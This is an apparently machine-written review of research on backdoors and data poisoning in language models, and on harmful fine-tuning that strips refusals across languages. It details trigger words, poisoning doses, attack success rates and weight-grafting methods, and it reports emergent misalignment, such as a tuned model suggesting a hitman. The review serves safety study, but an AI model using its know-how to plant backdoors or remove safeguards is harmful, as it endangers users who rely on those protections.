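He and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 26 languages, leaving the trigger untranslated and changing only the language of the answer. The success rate was above 98% for every language except Yoruba, where it was 95.7% after training in French and 88.7% after training in Chinese.

The model needs to detect the trigger only in the language where it learned the trigger. It then has to refuse in a different language, which is an ordinary task for a model that can translate. The result shows that the backdoor is not tied to particular French refusal words.

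### Whether more capable models transfer more

He et al. argue that backdoors spread more easily between languages in more powerful models. If so, the problem should grow as models improve, so the evidence for this claim deserves closer scrutiny than it usually gets.

The clearest support comes from four sizes of BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data. The backdoor's average success rate rose with model size. For backdoors that trigger a refusal in the language of the request, the largest model's average was almost twice the smallest's. These averages include the two poisoned languages, so if the backdoor worked equally well in those two at both sizes, its success rate in the other ten roughly tripled. Backdoors also succeeded more often in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5-turbo, particularly in Thai, which the researchers suspect GPT-3.5-turbo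 had not learned well.

Comparisons between model families are much less consistent. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma showed more transfer than BLOOM on every behaviour and averaged 95% on three of the four, which the researchers attributed to its greater ability. But Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed less transfer than Gemma, except for refusals in the language of the request, even though both outperform it on several public benchmarks. Llama 3 still showed less transfer when the researchers also counted bad answers in other languages. The hateful reply and the English refusal both failed on Qwen2.5, which tended to answer in the language of the request regardless of the training examples. That tendency has little to do with general ability.

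GPT-4o's results can't be compared with BLOOM's either, because the models were fine-tuned so differently. The remaining support for the claim is one series of four models and one pair, and at least two models don't fit it. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that transfer increases with how well a model handles the particular languages involved. This would explain the Thai results without requiring models with higher benchmark scores to transfer more.

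All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. GPT-4o already scored so close to 100% that a stronger model could hardly have done better on the same test. To find out whether capability still matters, researchers would need a harder test, such as one with less poisoned data or with clean data in the other languages, as in the BLOOM experiments.

### Later tests and poisoned pretraining

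In their survey, Li and colleagues repeated the brand attack on newer but smaller models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples in each of English, Chinese and French, and poisoned 10% of either the English or the Chinese examples. They made the poisoned answers either by inserting the brand at a random place or by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer around it. Across all 24 combinations of model, method and language pair, the brand never appeared in an unpoisoned language.

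Li and colleagues contrast this with rates of over 90% for BLOOM and GPT-4o, and suggest that small models lack the multilingual ability for transfer. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because poisoning Llama-3.2-3B in English hardly produced a backdoor that could spread. The attack worked only about 1% of the time even in English. The paper also describes no trigger sentence, so it is unclear whether it tested a backdoor or a general tendency to mention the brand.

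The replication's choice of behaviour also matters. When only one language was poisoned, brand mentions barely transferred in BLOOM either, except from English to Chinese. For the same language pairs, the rates in BLOOM were 4.0% from English to French, 49.3% from English to Chinese, 6.3% from Chinese to English and 0% from Chinese to French. Based on the original experiments, we would therefore expect roughly zero transfer for the three pairs other than English to Chinese. A fairer replication would poison two languages, use refusals instead of brand mentions, and first confirm that the backdoor works in the languages it was trained in.

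Backdoors can also enter during pretraining, and researchers have built models to study this. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters. Their developers put harmless triggers in the pretraining text to make the models switch language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how three Latin words make an 8-billion-parameter model continue an English text in French.

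These triggers are fixed strings, so their success doesn't show that a translation would work. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal, which the middle layers then carry forward. Harrasse and colleagues found that activity is most language-specific in the early layers. A translation has different tokens, so it probably wouldn't start the signal in this model. If the trigger in GPT-4o does depend on meaning, it must work differently.

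## Backdoors with one fixed trigger word, and why results differ between models

When Beniwal and colleagues planted a rare word as the trigger in three models, the backdoor spread to most of the other languages in one model and to almost none in another, even though a fixed trigger should make transfer easier. The model only has to keep reacting to the same characters when the text around them is in another language, rather than recognise, say, a Hindi translation of a Spanish phrase.

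### One word in six languages

The models were Aya Expanse (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma (7 billion). The researchers used the six languages that all three support: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA to sort sentences into four classes, from not toxic to highly toxic, with 4,000 training sentences per language. To plant the backdoor, they inserted "cf" into harmless sentences in one language and relabelled them as toxic.

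They poisoned 600, 800 or 1,000 sentences at a time. That is 2.5%, 3.3% or 4.2% of all the training data, or 15%, 20% or 25% of the data in the poisoned language. The 20,000 sentences in the other five languages stayed clean. Here are Gemma's attack success rates at the middle dose, in per cent:

| Trained in | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Hindi | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
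| English | 99.4 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 82.8 | 92.6 | 99.8 |
| Spanish | 98.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 80.4 | 92.6 | 100 |
| German | 46.8 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.4 | 53.4 | 98.0 |
| Italian | 97.8 | 24.6 | 100 | 99.4 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
| Hindi | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 86.6 | 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 86.2 | 35.8 | 99.4 | 28.2 | 64.0 | 100 |

Backdoors did not spread most readily between related languages. A backdoor trained in Italian worked on 97.8% of English sentences but only 24.6% of Spanish ones, and one trained in Portuguese worked far better in German than in Spanish.

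Like the averages for Aya and Gemma, Llama's average in the first version of the paper (18.4%) includes the same-language cells. Llama's 36 cells add up to 662.0, and its six same-language cells account for 333.6 of that. The mean of the other 30 is therefore:

(662.0 − 333.6) / 30 = 10.9%

The corrected mean was 1.2% for Aya and 66.4% for Gemma. The paper doesn't report any of the three means, but they can be calculated directly from its table.

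In the published version, which uses thirteen triggers instead of three, Beniwal and colleagues report transfer rates of 66.84% for Gemma, 54.26% for Llama and 41.41% for Aya. These figures are about three times too high because each is the sum, instead of the mean, of three averages for models poisoned in Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages. Dividing by three gives 22.3%, 18.1% and 13.8%, but these averages still include tests in the same language the model was poisoned in.

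### Hindi and the script of the trigger

Hindi stands out most in Gemma's grid because its backdoor rarely spread to other languages. English poisoning produced the attacker's label on 92.6% of Hindi sentences containing "cf", but Hindi poisoning produced it on an average of only 0.9% of sentences in the other five languages. The Hindi backdoor worked 86.6% of the time in Hindi, so a weak backdoor can't explain the low spread.

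The way the researchers wrote the trigger might explain why the results differ. They also report results for "cf" written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. These match the results for the Latin "cf" exactly, except in the Hindi column, so they probably used the same models and changed only the trigger in the Hindi test sentences. At the middle dose, the five European-language backdoors in Gemma worked on an average of 78.5% of Hindi sentences with the Latin spelling and 0.4% with the Devanagari one.

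The script of the trigger matters a great deal. In the one column that could show a difference, the two spellings have very different success rates. Beniwal and colleagues conclude from the spellings' similar average success rates that script makes no difference, but most of the cells in those averages are identical. The script of the surrounding sentence seems to matter little, since the Latin "cf" worked well inside Hindi text.

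The Hindi row has another problem. When the models are trained and tested in Hindi, the rate is the same with both spellings of the trigger, for all three models and all three doses, so the two sets of results probably repeat one measurement. It is unclear which spelling the Hindi training data contained. If it was Devanagari, the tests in the other languages used a trigger that the Hindi-trained model had never seen, and the 0.9% doesn't measure how well backdoors spread from Hindi.

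Other triggers don't show the one-way pattern. With the German word "uhr" ("clock") at the lowest dose, Gemma's backdoor barely transferred into or out of Hindi. When trained in English, it worked on at least 91% of sentences in each of the other European languages but on 0.4% in Hindi. When trained in Hindi, it worked on less than 1% of sentences in the other languages.

### Wrong labels without a backdoor

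A model that has become worse at its task may give the attacker's label by mistake. This is a concern for Llama, whose clean accuracy fell by 7 to 18 percentage points across the six languages when English was poisoned at the middle dose. In German, where the backdoor appeared to work 45.4% of the time, the model was right on only 55% of clean sentences.

Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the German result, however. When Portuguese was poisoned instead, Llama was about as inaccurate in German (56.5%), but it gave the attacker's label to only 1.6% of German sentences containing "cf". The researchers don't report how often each poisoned model gives the attacker's label to the same harmless sentences without "cf", which we would need to know to settle the matter.

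Llama's results with "Google" as the trigger are more convincing and look like real transfer. With a quarter of the Portuguese data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 92.8% of German and 71.2% of Spanish sentences, and clean accuracy in both languages stayed within about two points of the unpoisoned model's.

Gemma's unpoisoned version classified only 64.8% of English sentences correctly, while the version poisoned in English classified 86.5% correctly. Poisoning can't plausibly improve a classifier that much, so something probably went wrong in training the unpoisoned version. The high transfer in the grid is still credible, because the poisoned model labels clean sentences too accurately to be assigning toxic labels at random.

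Attack success can be misleading by itself, as the trigger "schuhe" ("shoes" in German) shows. At the highest dose, a Gemma model poisoned in Italian gave the attacker's "toxic" label to between 74% and 82% of trigger sentences in all six languages. But its clean accuracy was between 24% and 29%, about what guessing among four labels would give, so it was probably giving that label to most sentences with or without the trigger. Beniwal and colleagues include these runs in their averages. They also report that rare words work slightly better than common ones (19.3% against 16.6%), but the rare group includes "schuhe", so these runs may have raised its average.

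### More poison, less transfer

One would expect more poison to mean more transfer, or at least no less. Here are the mean success rates for each model without the same-language cells, in per cent:

| Trigger and dose | Aya | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", 2.5% | 2.3 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
| "cf", 3.3% | 1.2 | 10.9 | 66.4 |
| "cf", 4.2% | 0.9 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| "Google", 4.2% | 0.8 | 15.0 | 14.5 |

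At the largest number of poisoned sentences, only Gemma's Portuguese backdoor still spread widely to other languages. The English backdoor's average success rate on sentences in the other languages fell from 94.4% to 1.5% with 200 more poisoned sentences.

Differences in training could be responsible. Beniwal and colleagues tried three to five passes through the data, two learning rates, one ten times the other, and several adapter sizes, but they don't report which settings each run used. Stronger training can turn partial transfer into almost complete transfer, so if the settings varied between doses, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dose.

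The composition of the training data may also have mattered. At the highest dose, Aya's clean accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points in whichever language was poisoned and hardly changed in the others. If the four toxicity classes were equally common, each language had 1,000 harmless training sentences, and the highest dose poisoned all of them. The model could then fit the German examples, for instance, by labelling every harmless German sentence as toxic, with or without "cf". That rule would apply only to German, so it wouldn't transfer to other languages. This would explain both the lost accuracy and the lost transfer, but the paper describes the data only as balanced, so the class sizes are a guess.

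Even at lower doses, the rules "a sentence with 'cf' is toxic" and "an English sentence with 'cf' is toxic" fit the training data about equally well, because "cf" is very rare in the clean sentences. The first rule would produce complete transfer to other languages and the second none. Small details of training could determine which rule a model learns, and this would explain why so many results are close to either 0% or 100%.

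Aya's results fit this account. The backdoor worked on more than 97% of English, Spanish and German sentences when Aya was poisoned in Portuguese at the lowest dose with the Italian trigger "parola" ("word"), although Aya looks almost immune in the table above. Its clean accuracy was normal. At the middle dose, the same attack worked on 39.8% of English sentences and less than 8% of Spanish and German ones. Beniwal and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so some of the apparent difference between models may be due to chance.

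### Pretraining and architecture as explanations

Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to architecture and to the mix of languages in pretraining, but their data can't establish either cause. They don't report how much text in each language the three models were trained on, and the models differ in many other ways, including their tokenizers and their earlier instruction tuning. An attempt to trace the trigger's effect inside the models didn't identify a cause either.

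The little we know about the pretraining mix counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that more multilingual pretraining means more transfer. Aya had the least transfer of the three models, although its developers built it to be multilingual and He and colleagues class Llama 3 and Gemma as English-centric. Gemma's architecture and pretraining were also the same at every dose, but its transfer varied from 13.8% to 66.4%. With "Google" as the trigger, Gemma's transfer was no higher than Llama's.

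The models probably do differ to some extent. Aya was close to zero with almost every trigger, and He and colleagues also found more transfer in Gemma than in Llama 3, using different tasks and translated triggers. But the two results agree less than they seem to, because Llama 3's low score in that study came partly from answering in languages the scoring didn't count. That can't happen when the answer is a label.

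Nobody knows whether the ranking would hold for current models. All three date from 2024, and the only task was toxicity labelling.

### Fixed and translated triggers compared

Beniwal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the near-perfect transfer in GPT-4o, where the trigger was a translated sentence. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Aya, Llama and Gemma | BLOOM | GPT-4o |
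|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "cf", unchanged | Translated sentence | Translated sentence |
| Task | Choosing one of four labels | Answering requests | Answering requests |
| Poisoned languages | One | One or two | One |
| Share of that language's data | 15–25% | Usually 20% | 20% |
| Clean data in other languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average transfer | 1.2%, 10.9% and 66.4% | 7.5% from one language, 54–66% from two (hateful reply) | At least 95% (refusal) |

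The type of trigger doesn't explain the difference in results, because a fixed trigger worked better than translated ones in BLOOM. He et al. left the English sentence "I like this topic." untranslated in the Spanish and Indonesian training data and in all the tests. For three of the four behaviours, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time on average across the twelve languages, about 35 percentage points more than with translated triggers.

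With an average that high, no language can have been below 40%. With a translated trigger, the hateful reply never appeared in German and appeared on 0.5% of Thai requests. BLOOM could evidently give the attacker's answer in these languages but had failed to recognise the translated trigger. The fixed trigger had one drawback for an attacker. When the model was supposed to refuse in the language of the request, it mostly refused in Spanish or Indonesian, which would look odd to a Thai user.

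The number of poisoned languages is a better explanation. If the trigger appears with the bad answer in both Spanish and Indonesian, a rule that applies only to Spanish no longer fits the training data. With only one language poisoned, BLOOM's average of 7.5% falls between Aya's and Llama's, so the two studies hardly disagree on these three models.

GPT-4o's fine-tuning data included no clean examples in other languages, so nothing in training restricted the backdoor to the poisoned language. Gemma was trained on clean data in five other languages and the backdoor still spread, so clean data doesn't reliably prevent transfer. The task could also matter, because a label is the same in every language, which should help a backdoor spread. But nobody has tested both tasks on the same model with the same trigger.

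To separate these factors, researchers could fine-tune Gemma and Aya with identical settings and vary the trigger ("cf" or a translated sentence), the task (labels or refusals) and the presence of clean data in other languages. Each of the eight combinations per model would need several runs with different random seeds and a count of how often the bad answer appears without the trigger. Training data poisoned in only one language is ambiguous because it fits both a general rule and one restricted to that language. A smaller experiment could test whether this ambiguity is the cause by putting "cf" into two languages while keeping the total number of poisoned sentences the same. If it is, the backdoor should spread much further into the four languages that stay clean.

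## How fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in others

Unlike a backdoor, weakened refusals need no trigger, so the model doesn't have to recognise a particular word or phrase in a new language. The training data also lacks the ordinary examples that teach a backdoored model when to behave normally. Both differences should make it easier for weakened refusals to spread to other languages, and they do spread strongly when the training data is deliberately harmful.

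### One hundred harmful examples

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples in English could undo a model's safety training in English. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), Poppi, Yong and colleagues were the first to show that the damage spreads to other languages. They took 100 harmful requests with compliant answers from a public English dataset and machine-translated them into eight more languages, including Italian, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on one language at a time, for a single pass, and tested each fine-tuned model in all nine languages.

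Two other models judged the answers, and an answer counted as a violation only if both judges called it harmful. This avoids false alarms, but it also tends to count unclear answers as safe. Here are Qwen-2's violation rates before and after tuning in English, in per cent:

| Tested language | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Italian | 6.1 | 50.2 | 44.1 |
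| Chinese | 0.0 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Bengali | 9.0 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Arabic | 3.4 | 42.5 | 39.1 |

The average rise in the four languages absent from the training data was 40.7 percentage points, or 80% of the rise in English. Llama-3.1 changed even more after English tuning. Its violation rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali and from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic. Poppi and colleagues report that tuning in any of the nine languages raised violations in all the others.

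The harmful answers may not be the only reason refusals weakened. Each training example began with an instruction telling the model always to do what users ask, and the results by language include no comparison model tuned on harmless examples with the same instruction. The tuned models kept most of their general knowledge, although Qwen-2's accuracy on a Bengali knowledge test fell from 50.5% to 42.0%.

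### Finding the weights responsible

Poppi and colleagues suspected that the damage spreads because a model's refusals depend on weights that all its languages use. To look for these weights, they developed a method called safety information localisation, which gives every weight a score:

score = |(θ_ft − θ_pre) · ∇L|

Here θ_pre is the weight before fine-tuning and θ_ft is the same weight afterwards. L is the model's loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and ∇L is how fast that loss changes as the weight changes. The product of the gradient and the weight's change estimates how much that change affected how likely the model is to give those answers. A weight that changed by 0.001 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.002, while one that changed by 0.01 with a gradient of 0.05 scores only 0.0005.

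The examples used for scoring can be in a different language from the training data. One can tune a model in English, score its weights with Italian examples, and so find the weights through which English tuning affected Italian answers. Poppi and colleagues used 16 examples for each scoring. They marked the top 20% of weights with a 1 and the rest with a 0, which gives a mask, γ. They then copied the marked weights from the tuned model into the original one, a step called grafting:

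θ_graft = (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre + γ ⊙ θ_ft

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Grafting 20% of the weights made the model about as harmful in English as full fine-tuning did. Choosing weights only by how much they had changed meant grafting more of them to get the same effect.

To compare languages, the researchers calculated a shared information ratio, the number of weights that two masks have in common divided by the number in one mask. Two random masks would have a ratio of 20%. As a second baseline, they made a mask from harmless instructions in the language of the tuning data. Each row below compares the tuned language's mask with the others, for Qwen-2, in per cent:

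| Tuned in | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 90.5 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 36.2 |
| Italian | 83.4 | 100 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 84.6 | 100 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 36.9 |

After English tuning, 45.8% of the weights in each language's mask were in all five languages' masks. These shared weights made up about 9% of the model's weights. If the five masks had been random and independent, 0.16% of each mask would have been shared.

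### What the overlap proves

Some overlap is inevitable because all the masks in a row come from the same fine-tuned model, so a weight that changed a lot during fine-tuning will tend to score highly in any language. The harmless baseline accounts for this, and the overlap between languages is clearly above that baseline.

But the baseline also changes the subject matter, whereas the harmful examples in different languages appear to be translations of each other. The high overlap might only mean that a model uses the same weights for the same sentences in two languages, whatever they are about. Poppi and colleagues don't report the comparison that would settle this, between masks for harmless English instructions and masks for their Italian translations. If those also overlapped by 90%, the overlap would not be specific to safety.

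Overlap also poorly predicts how much a model's behaviour changes. Poppi and colleagues add in the 2025 published version that Qwen-2 tuned in Chinese had a higher violation rate in English than in Chinese, even though the two masks shared only 70% of their weights.

Grafting gives better evidence, because it changes what the model does. Grafting only the weights common to all five masks raised violations in every language, by 37% to 67% of the rise from full fine-tuning. So the shared weights are enough to cause much of the damage, but not all. The researchers also grafted shared weights from the tuned Llama-3.1 into a version of Llama-3.1 that other developers had adapted to Turkish. Its violation rate in Turkish rose from 2.9% to 19.4%, although the researchers had not used Turkish to choose the weights.

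### Why freezing the weights failed

A developer who knew which weights control refusals might try to protect a model by freezing them during fine-tuning. Poppi and colleagues froze the weights common to all five masks, repeated the attack, and searched for the weights that now weakened refusals. Grafting this new set into the original Qwen-2 gave violation rates of 30.5% in English and 30.8% in Bengali, close to the 31.7% and 29.8% from the first set.

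The researchers conclude that fine-tuning found an alternative pathway, and the violation rates support this. Freezing 9% of the weights leaves 91% free to change, and the training rewards any change that makes compliant answers more probable. The researchers also point out that the new weights had no overlap with the frozen ones, but this isn't evidence for their conclusion. A frozen weight doesn't move, so θ_ft − θ_pre is zero and the formula always gives it a score of zero.

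The freezing may still have made the attack less efficient. The new masks for different languages were 99.9% identical. If they again covered 20% of the weights, the second graft was therefore about twice as large as the first, but it did no more damage.

### Shared safety neurons

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of untuned models to find those that matter for safety in more than one language. They use "neuron" for a single row or column of the matrices in a model's attention layers. For each language, they found the 3% of neurons whose removal most changed the model's output on harmful requests, then discarded those that were also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. They call the remaining neurons the language's safety neurons. Thai's shared safety neurons, for example, are those that are also safety neurons in English.

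Switching off each language's safety neurons raised the average share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from 15.6% to 41.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.2% to 67.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed this share by less than two percentage points. Switching off only the safety neurons shared with English raised the share in the other languages from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama.

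Across both benchmarks, the shared neurons raised attack success by 6 to 12 points, much less than the 26 to 37 points for the full sets, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. Some difference is expected because the shared neurons are a subset, but the smaller effect is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusals in other languages rely mainly on English machinery. It is more consistent with the grafting results, in which shared weights also explained only part of the damage.

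The shared neurons make up less than 0.3% of the total, while Poppi and colleagues found 9% of weights in all five masks. These figures don't conflict, because neurons and weights are different units and the researchers chose the cut-offs. Neither figure measures how much of a model is devoted to refusing.

### Harmless data in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small Gemma model on harmless Portuguese data weakened its refusals. Their study covered 357 models made from six small ones in the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. They translated the same harmless examples into nine languages, including English, Chinese, Danish and Irish, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then gave every model the same 440 harmful requests.

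Only the English test of a model tuned in another language measures transfer, because the other test (the "local" one) is in the tuning language itself. Here are compliance rates in the English test for the three smallest models, with the stronger of two adapter settings, in per cent:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned in English | Tuned in Portuguese | Tuned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
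| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

In Gemma and Llama, tuning in Portuguese or Hindi weakened English refusals more than tuning in English did. This is surprising if the effects of tuning simply fade as languages become less similar. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far tuning shifted each model's internal separation of harmful from harmless English prompts. English tuning caused the largest shift in five of the six models, so foreign-language data does not seem to disturb the models more. Those English-tuned models often stayed closest to their original compliance rates.

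Fine-tuning in one language can have the opposite effect in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B in Hindi made it more compliant in English but less compliant in Hindi, where its compliance rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%.

The study's best-known result, a fourfold rise in compliance, comes from Gemma-3-4B tuned and tested in Portuguese, so it does not show transfer between languages. When the same base model was tuned in another language and tested in English, it usually became less compliant. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English regardless of the tuning language, but in the local tests its compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

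The pattern depends heavily on the model family. In a smaller set of runs with larger models, Llama-3.1-8B again became more compliant in English, more so after tuning in English than in Hindi, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. The amount of online text in the tuning language didn't significantly predict the effect on English in any of the six small models, though with only nine languages, the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

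Hawkins and colleagues also say that tuning in other languages amplifies the safety effects of English tuning. They base this on the ratio of compliance after tuning to compliance before, and a low starting rate inflates that ratio. In Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese tuning multiplied compliance by 3.4 in Portuguese and 2.4 in English, but compliance rose by almost the same number of percentage points in both languages.

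Small differences between these models deserve little weight. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores vary surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Averaging over three seeds reduces random variation but doesn't account for variation caused by the choice of settings. The large contrasts, such as Gemma-3-1B's rise from 30.2% to 76.8%, are probably reliable.

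Fine-tuning on harmful data weakened refusals in both models that Poppi and colleagues attacked, while harmless data weakened them in some models and strengthened them in others. This makes sense because harmful examples train a model directly to comply, whereas any change in refusals from harmless examples is a side effect, which need not be the same in every model.

### Is it harder to teach refusals than to remove them?

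A hundred examples in one language can remove refusals in many others. But Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) conclude in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that safety training in English does not protect other languages equally well. They started with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters from which other developers had removed most refusals. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and always made a refusal the better answer.

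One version of each model saw 2,889 English examples. The researchers tested it in English and eleven other European languages. The table sets their results beside the harmful tuning of Qwen-2, with average rates of harmful answers in per cent:

| English training data | In English | In other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Qwen-2-7B (Poppi and colleagues) | 0.0 → 50.8 | 4.6 → 45.3 |
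| Refusals, Llama 8B (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | 74.7 → 0.9 | 58.0 → 2.7 |
| Refusals, Llama 70B (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | 81.1 → 0.05 | 66.7 → 5.6 |

On these figures, refusals trained in English spread to other languages at least as well as compliance trained in English did. The conclusion that English-only training is insufficient rests on the 70-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%, but it also used twelve times as many examples, so the extra languages may not account for all of the improvement. In the smaller model, English-only training did slightly better than training on all twelve (an average of 2.5% harmful answers against 3.5%), but the model often answered in the wrong language.

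Part of the asymmetry therefore arises because attackers and developers judge the same degree of transfer by different standards. An attacker can be satisfied with removing most refusals in most languages, but a developer has to worry about the weakest language, because a user with bad intentions can translate a request into it.

Zhang and colleagues found a more serious failure, in which safety training in English made one model much easier to attack. They trained only the English safety neurons of three models, using refusals in English. Average attack success on one benchmark fell from 30.2% to 7.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.6% to 12.2% in Qwen3-8B, but rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in Gemma-2-9B. Adding translated refusals lowered the rate to about 1% or less in all three. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also reports that training on high-resource languages alone consistently works less well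 than training that includes other languages.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The best-tested explanation is that harmful requests produce a weaker internal signal of harm in some languages than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examined three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harmfulness score calculated from the models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well in the low-resource languages. But harmful requests scored lower there, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

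Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and that harmful requests score 9 in English and 4 in Yoruba. Training the model to comply with the English requests has to raise the threshold above 9, so the model will also answer every request with a lower score, whatever its language. Training it to refuse the English requests only requires a threshold below 9, so the threshold can stay at 5 and the model will still answer the Yoruba requests.

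Aziz and colleagues tested the first part of this account, the lower scores, but not whether fine-tuning acts like a moving threshold. They also showed that pushing a model's internal activity towards "harmful" restored many refusals, though lower-resource languages needed a stronger push. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) fits the account in one respect. Removing the English refusal direction (a pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse) raised attack success in Belarusian from 16% to 91%, while adding it did little in languages that the model represents very differently from English.

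However, one result seems to conflict with the threshold account, which also implies that refusals learned in a low-scoring language should protect English. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller Llama on Latvian refusals, harmful answers fell to 8.1% in Latvian but only to 35.0% in English. Training it on English refusals instead brought them down to 6.2% in Latvian. This may not be a fair test, because removing the model's refusals beforehand had changed the activity that such a score depends on. Still, a model probably also learns less from text in a language it knows badly.

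Another possibility is that a refusal takes several steps, and an attack only has to break one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the middle layers of a multilingual model detected harm in nearly the same way in English and several Indian languages. The later change that produced the refusal was almost unrelated to this detection. Harmful fine-tuning could interrupt either step, whereas safety training needs both to work in every language. Nobody has tested this explanation by fine-tuning a model.

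English safety training may also have little effect on a model that already refuses harmful requests in English. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' Gemma fulfilled only 0.8% of harmful English requests on the benchmark where it later got worse, and their Llama fulfilled 5.6%. Krasnodębska and colleagues' models had lost most of their refusals and gave harmful answers to at least 75% of harmful requests, so they had much more room to improve. That would explain why English training helped them so much, but not why Gemma got worse. One could test this explanation by taking a model that refuses about half of all harmful requests in every language, then training one copy to refuse in English and another to comply.

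As with a backdoor planted in one language, a model trained on English refusals could learn either a general rule or one that applies only in English. The same is true of training on harmful English answers, so this ambiguity can't explain the asymmetry. But it could explain why training on refusals in more languages also makes the model safer in languages left out of the training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on refusals in English and several other languages but not Bengali, attack success in Bengali fell from at least 66% to between 13% and 15%.

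## Emergent misalignment in languages absent from the fine-tuning data

Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusals in that the model gives harmful answers even to harmless questions. It seems to spread to other languages, but the abstract of the only direct test includes no rates, so any estimate of how far it spreads must rely mostly on experiments in English.

### Insecure code and eight questions

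Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw, given without comment or warning. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight ordinary questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, the tuned model suggested hiring a hitman.

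Later studies mostly reuse these eight questions, which also cover how to make a quick buck, whom to invite to a dinner party and what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

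Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. The first was trained on secure code, the second on the same insecure code but with users asking for it, for instance to teach a class, and the third to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in a similar way, so the researchers suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the answers. The insecure-code models typically still refused harmful requests, so the spread of weakened refusals between languages is not evidence that emergent misalignment spreads too.

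### Eight languages in Tiny Aya

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, directly tests whether emergent misalignment spreads to languages absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English data and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The developers had already trained the models on 70 languages, including these eight (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, *Tiny Aya*, 2026).

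The researchers found misalignment in every language, but the amount varied. They also found what appears to be a shared misalignment direction in the model's internal activity, and transfer was strongest in the languages whose activity overlapped most with it. The abstract doesn't rank the languages or mention a control model fine-tuned on harmless English data. Its description would fit a misalignment rate of either 2% or 20% in Yoruba.

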